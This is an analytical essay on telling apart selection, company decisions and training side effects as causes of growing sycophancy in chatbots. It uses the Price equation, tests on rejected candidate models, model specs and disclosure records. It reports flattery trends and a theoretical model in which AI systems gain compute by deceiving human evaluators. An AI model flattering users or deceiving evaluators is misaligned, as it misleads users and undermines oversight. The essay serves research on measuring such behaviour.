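| Assistant | Share of use before | Praise before | Growth factor | Share of use after | Praise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 0.9 | 45% | 12% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 1.0 | 30% | 21% |
| Third | 20% | 40% | 1.25 | 25% | 36% |

The average rate of unearned praise rises from 19% to 20.7%. Total use stays the same, so *w̄* is 1 and the two terms are

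Cov(*w*, *z*) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 1.0 × 20 + 0.2 × 1.25 × 40) − 19 = 1.5

E(*w* Δ*z*) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 × (−4) = 0.2

Users moving between products account for 1.5 of the 1.7 points. Only the remaining 0.2 points could be behavioural drift.

The split depends partly on a convention. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) explains that the Price equation's first term holds the variants' values constant, while its second term uses their updated frequencies. If the second term used the old shares of use instead, changes inside the assistants would account for 0.5 points and movement between them for 1.2. Analysts should state which shares they used, because the same data can produce different splits.

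The equation also does not explain why the third assistant gained users. They may have chosen it because it was cheaper or better at writing code. In Sober's terms, there would then be selection of flattery but not selection for it. *Price's equation made clear* adds that only some covariances represent selection, and describes the equation's second term as everything that is not selection. For chatbots, that includes deliberate changes, side effects and chance.

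It is hard to tell from a trend alone whether selection had a larger effect than decisions and side effects. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details, which simplified the songs. In the third, complex songs attracted more learners, but forgetting had a stronger effect. Complexity declined by almost the same amount in all three versions. Similarly, chatbots could become more flattering even while users were switching to blunter ones, if training increased flattery by more than the switching reduced it.

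### Selection hidden inside a company

In the example, the second term treats each company as a single unit, so it can hide selection among a company's candidate updates. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a simulation study of how societies use resources, deals with a similar problem by separating selection between groups from selection within them. For AI, the groups are companies and the members are their candidate updates.

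Suppose the first assistant's company had prepared four candidates, with unearned praise in 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% of answers, and launched the last. The old version's rate was 10% and the candidates average 10.5%, so training added 0.5 points and the choice among candidates added another 1.5. The company has 45% of use at the end, so its choice adds almost 0.7 points to the industry average. That is more than three times the second term, which is small because the third assistant's decline cancels most of the first assistant's rise.

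One launch proves little, since even a company that chose by lot would often pick a candidate with more praise than average. A better test covers many launches. For each one, a researcher measures flattery in the released candidate and in the rejected ones, then notes whether the released candidate is above the median of its rivals. If the choice has nothing to do with flattery and the number of rivals is odd, the chance of this is exactly one half. The probability of getting at least 16 such results in 20 updates is

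(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.6%

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 such results. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only an excess of flattery. The researcher must also choose the behaviour in advance, because someone who checked fifty unrelated behaviours would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one result this extreme by luck.

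The test can easily miss weak selection. With ten candidates per update and a correlation of 0.2 between flattery and user satisfaction, the released candidate would be more flattering than its median rival only about 62% of the time. Twenty updates would give a statistically significant result less than one time in five, and a reliable test would need about a hundred updates. Recording how much more or less flattering the released candidate is than its rivals, instead of only whether it ranks above them, would reduce the number needed to about sixty. Errors in measuring flattery would increase both the hundred and the sixty. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so researchers would probably have to combine results from several products.

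If the more flattering candidate won sixteen times out of twenty, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but staff might have favoured it because they like a warm assistant or believe that customers do. To test this, researchers could look at pairs of candidates that users had rated equally. If staff chose only by ratings, the more flattering candidate should win about half of these comparisons. If it wins much more often, something besides the ratings favoured it, perhaps a deliberate preference or a good impression in informal testing. The minutes of launch meetings could help show which.

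Suppose flattery kept rising even though the released candidate was more flattering than the median candidate in only ten of twenty updates. That would point to something in training that made all the candidates more flattering, such as a new reward signal or an instruction to the people who write example answers. If retraining without the signal made the rise disappear, the signal caused it. Investigators would still need the company's records to tell whether anyone had intended that effect.

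Companies do find such side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI would probably have kept the version if the side effect had been too small for the monitoring to detect.

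### A line of models without selection

A company could measure selection more directly by developing two lines of models from the same starting point. It would build each new set of candidates from the one users rated highest in the first line, and from one picked at random in the second. Everything else, including the training methods, would stay the same. If flattery rose by eight points in the first line and five in the second, choosing by ratings would account for about three points. The company would have to repeat the experiment, because two lines can also differ by chance.

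Pilgrim and colleagues used this kind of baseline in their arithmetic market, where rewriting prompts at random may have made agents more accurate without any selection. Nettle describes a simpler version from psychology, in which one person hears a story and retells it to the next, who retells it in turn. Everyone has exactly one successor, so selection is impossible, yet the retellings change in consistent directions. Liu and Han's eight language models similarly drifted together without competing.

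Researchers can also measure both forces in the same setting. In research by Eriksson and Coultas that Nettle cites, people retold stories and chose which stories to read. Disgusting details became more prominent in both cases. An equivalent AI study would measure whether retraining adds flattery and, separately, whether users choose the more flattering of two versions. Researchers have studied both questions, but not yet for the same commercial product over several updates.

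Recent work applies the Price equation to AI mainly in theory. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. Biologists can often ignore the equation's second term because mutations are random, but AI systems would change their successors in a particular direction. In Harris's model, the systems' average success does not necessarily increase without further assumptions. If deceiving human evaluators wins a system extra computing power, selection favours both deception and real ability. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement could reduce this risk.

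If that suggestion is right, flattery should increase faster in current models that companies select by user ratings than in those they select by whether the code runs. More flattery in a coding model would not refute the suggestion, because training could also be the cause. In the open model OLMo 3, agreement with users rose most during a training stage that rewarded checkable answers. Researchers would still need to separate the effects of selection from those of training.

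### Comparing products and countries

How a company earns money should affect which updates it keeps. Advertising income depends on how much time and attention people give a product, while subscription income depends on whether they want to renew. Businesses that buy an assistant for their software may care more about whether it completes its tasks. If flattery helps hold people's attention, a product that starts to carry advertising should become more flattering than an otherwise similar one that does not.

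Researchers could send the same prompts to both products before and after the advertising begins. Suppose unearned praise rises from 20% to 26% in the product with advertising and from 20% to 22% in the other. The two-point rise common to both probably has a shared cause, and advertising might explain the other four points. This assumes that the products would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can check by measuring both for several months beforehand.

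An update from October 2026 shows how such a comparison could go wrong. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements, the company made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people who were on the Free and Go plans or not signed in. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. The difference came from OpenAI's decision to reduce flattery for the first group, but someone who compared the plans in November without knowing this might have concluded that expensive subscriptions encourage flattery. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why it started with that group.

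Plans also attract different users and often run different models. If a company uses the same weights for all its customers, flattery that won over free users can also appear in the version businesses use. Comparing free and business plans would then show no difference, even though selection had changed both.

Laws that apply in only one country allow a similar comparison, provided the company doesn't change its product everywhere. Luka blocked Replika in Italy and removed erotic role-play for users elsewhere, which left no unaffected group to compare. If a company keeps separate versions, compliance should produce a sudden difference between them around the date a rule takes effect. If fear of lawsuits affects many small choices, the difference should grow over several updates. But a company can also comply in stages, so a gradual change doesn't rule out compliance.

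OpenAI promises in its published rules, according to a copy on the developer site CSDN, to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including those it makes because of local laws. If OpenAI keeps that promise, a large undisclosed difference between countries is less likely to be deliberate. This test requires following one product in two countries through a change in the law. The studies of Chinese censorship instead compared models from different countries, or one model's answers about different countries.

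### Published rules as a record of decisions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI publishes new versions in a public repository but does not announce each one in a blog post. The versions are dated, so anyone can compare two of them and see when a rule changed. If a new rule calls for a behaviour that then becomes more common, a decision is the most likely explanation. If a model shifts away from an existing rule, as ChatGPT did when it became more flattering in April 2025, a side effect or selection is more likely.

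Refusals are a useful example. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI changed the Spec's recommended refusal style to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near safety limits more helpful and transparent. Ford and colleagues found fewer outright refusals in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, which fits that decision. But GPT-5 had come out the month before, so OpenAI may have made the choice before adding it to the Spec. They also found that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers. OpenAI's description of the new style doesn't include this change, so the increase, if real, is better explained as a side effect.

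Rules can also follow behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. When training accidentally teaches something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. A trend that nobody chose could therefore become official policy. A rule that appears a year after the behaviour changed is weak evidence that someone decided on the change beforehand.

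Notes about individual updates can be more specific than general rules. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on its Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally shortened reasoning on the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. Only the company's own account shows that the first change was a decision and the second a side effect.

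OpenAI had also made another small cut to the Standard setting on 3 February, based on testing. Each cut was deliberate, but shorter reasoning can affect behaviour unrelated to speed, as it did in Kaplan's experiments. If a series of such cuts made answers less careful, that would be a side effect of OpenAI's decisions about speed.

Corrections can reveal behaviour that a company did not want. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The habit could have come from selection for longer conversations, since a teaser invites another message, or from imitation of web articles in the training data. OpenAI says its Model Spec commits it to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that does not benefit them. This makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted the teasers, but does not show where they came from.

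Changes to the rules can also make later trends harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the version of 29 October 2026 with an earlier one and found them broadly similar. However, OpenAI had moved the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions to a level that users can explicitly override. If agents later warn users less often about such effects, this decision may be part of the reason. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance, so the new version will be less useful for judging whether the company intended a future change in tone.

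Anthropic's constitution can help in the same way where it mentions specific faults, such as needless caveats. But Mowshowitz notes that it emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec relies more on rules. General advice to be caring or honest fits many rates of medical warnings, so a change in that rate may neither follow from the document nor violate it.

Researchers should also judge each model by the rules that applied when it came out, because an older model can fail a test if the company has since changed those rules. OpenAI's newer models score better on the tests it has published for compliance with the Spec. The company believes the improvement is mostly real but acknowledges a small effect from judging older models by more recent policies.

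### The records outsiders lack

The Spec leaves out many internal policies and covers the model, not the whole product. For most changes, outsiders would need records that companies rarely publish:

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Rejected candidates, or their answers to a fixed set of questions | Whether released versions consistently differ from rejected ones |
| The scores, comments and minutes from each launch decision | Whether staff knew about a behaviour and wanted it |
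| The reward signals for each version, and training runs without them | Whether one signal caused the change |
| Instructions to people who write or grade example answers | Whether the company asked for the behaviour |
| Dated changes to system prompts, filters and settings | Whether the change came from outside the weights |
| Use of each version by plan and country | The growth factors in the Price equation |

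Existing disclosure duties would provide only some of the evidence needed to tell selection apart from decisions and side effects. The EU's AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices and what each model is designed to optimise for, and to give these documents to the EU's AI Office on request. The documents could reveal a decision or a badly chosen reward signal, but they are not public, and the Act does not specifically require records of model versions the company rejected. California's companion chatbot law will require operators to report yearly counts of crisis referrals, and subpoenas and lawsuits may reveal internal messages about particular incidents.

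The test on rejected candidates needs much less. For each launch, a company could publish how the released version ranked against the rejected candidates on a few behaviours, without publishing the models or users' conversations. An outside auditor would have to choose the behaviours after the launch but before seeing the ranks. Otherwise the company could pick its candidates to look good on those behaviours, or publish only the behaviours on which it already looked good.
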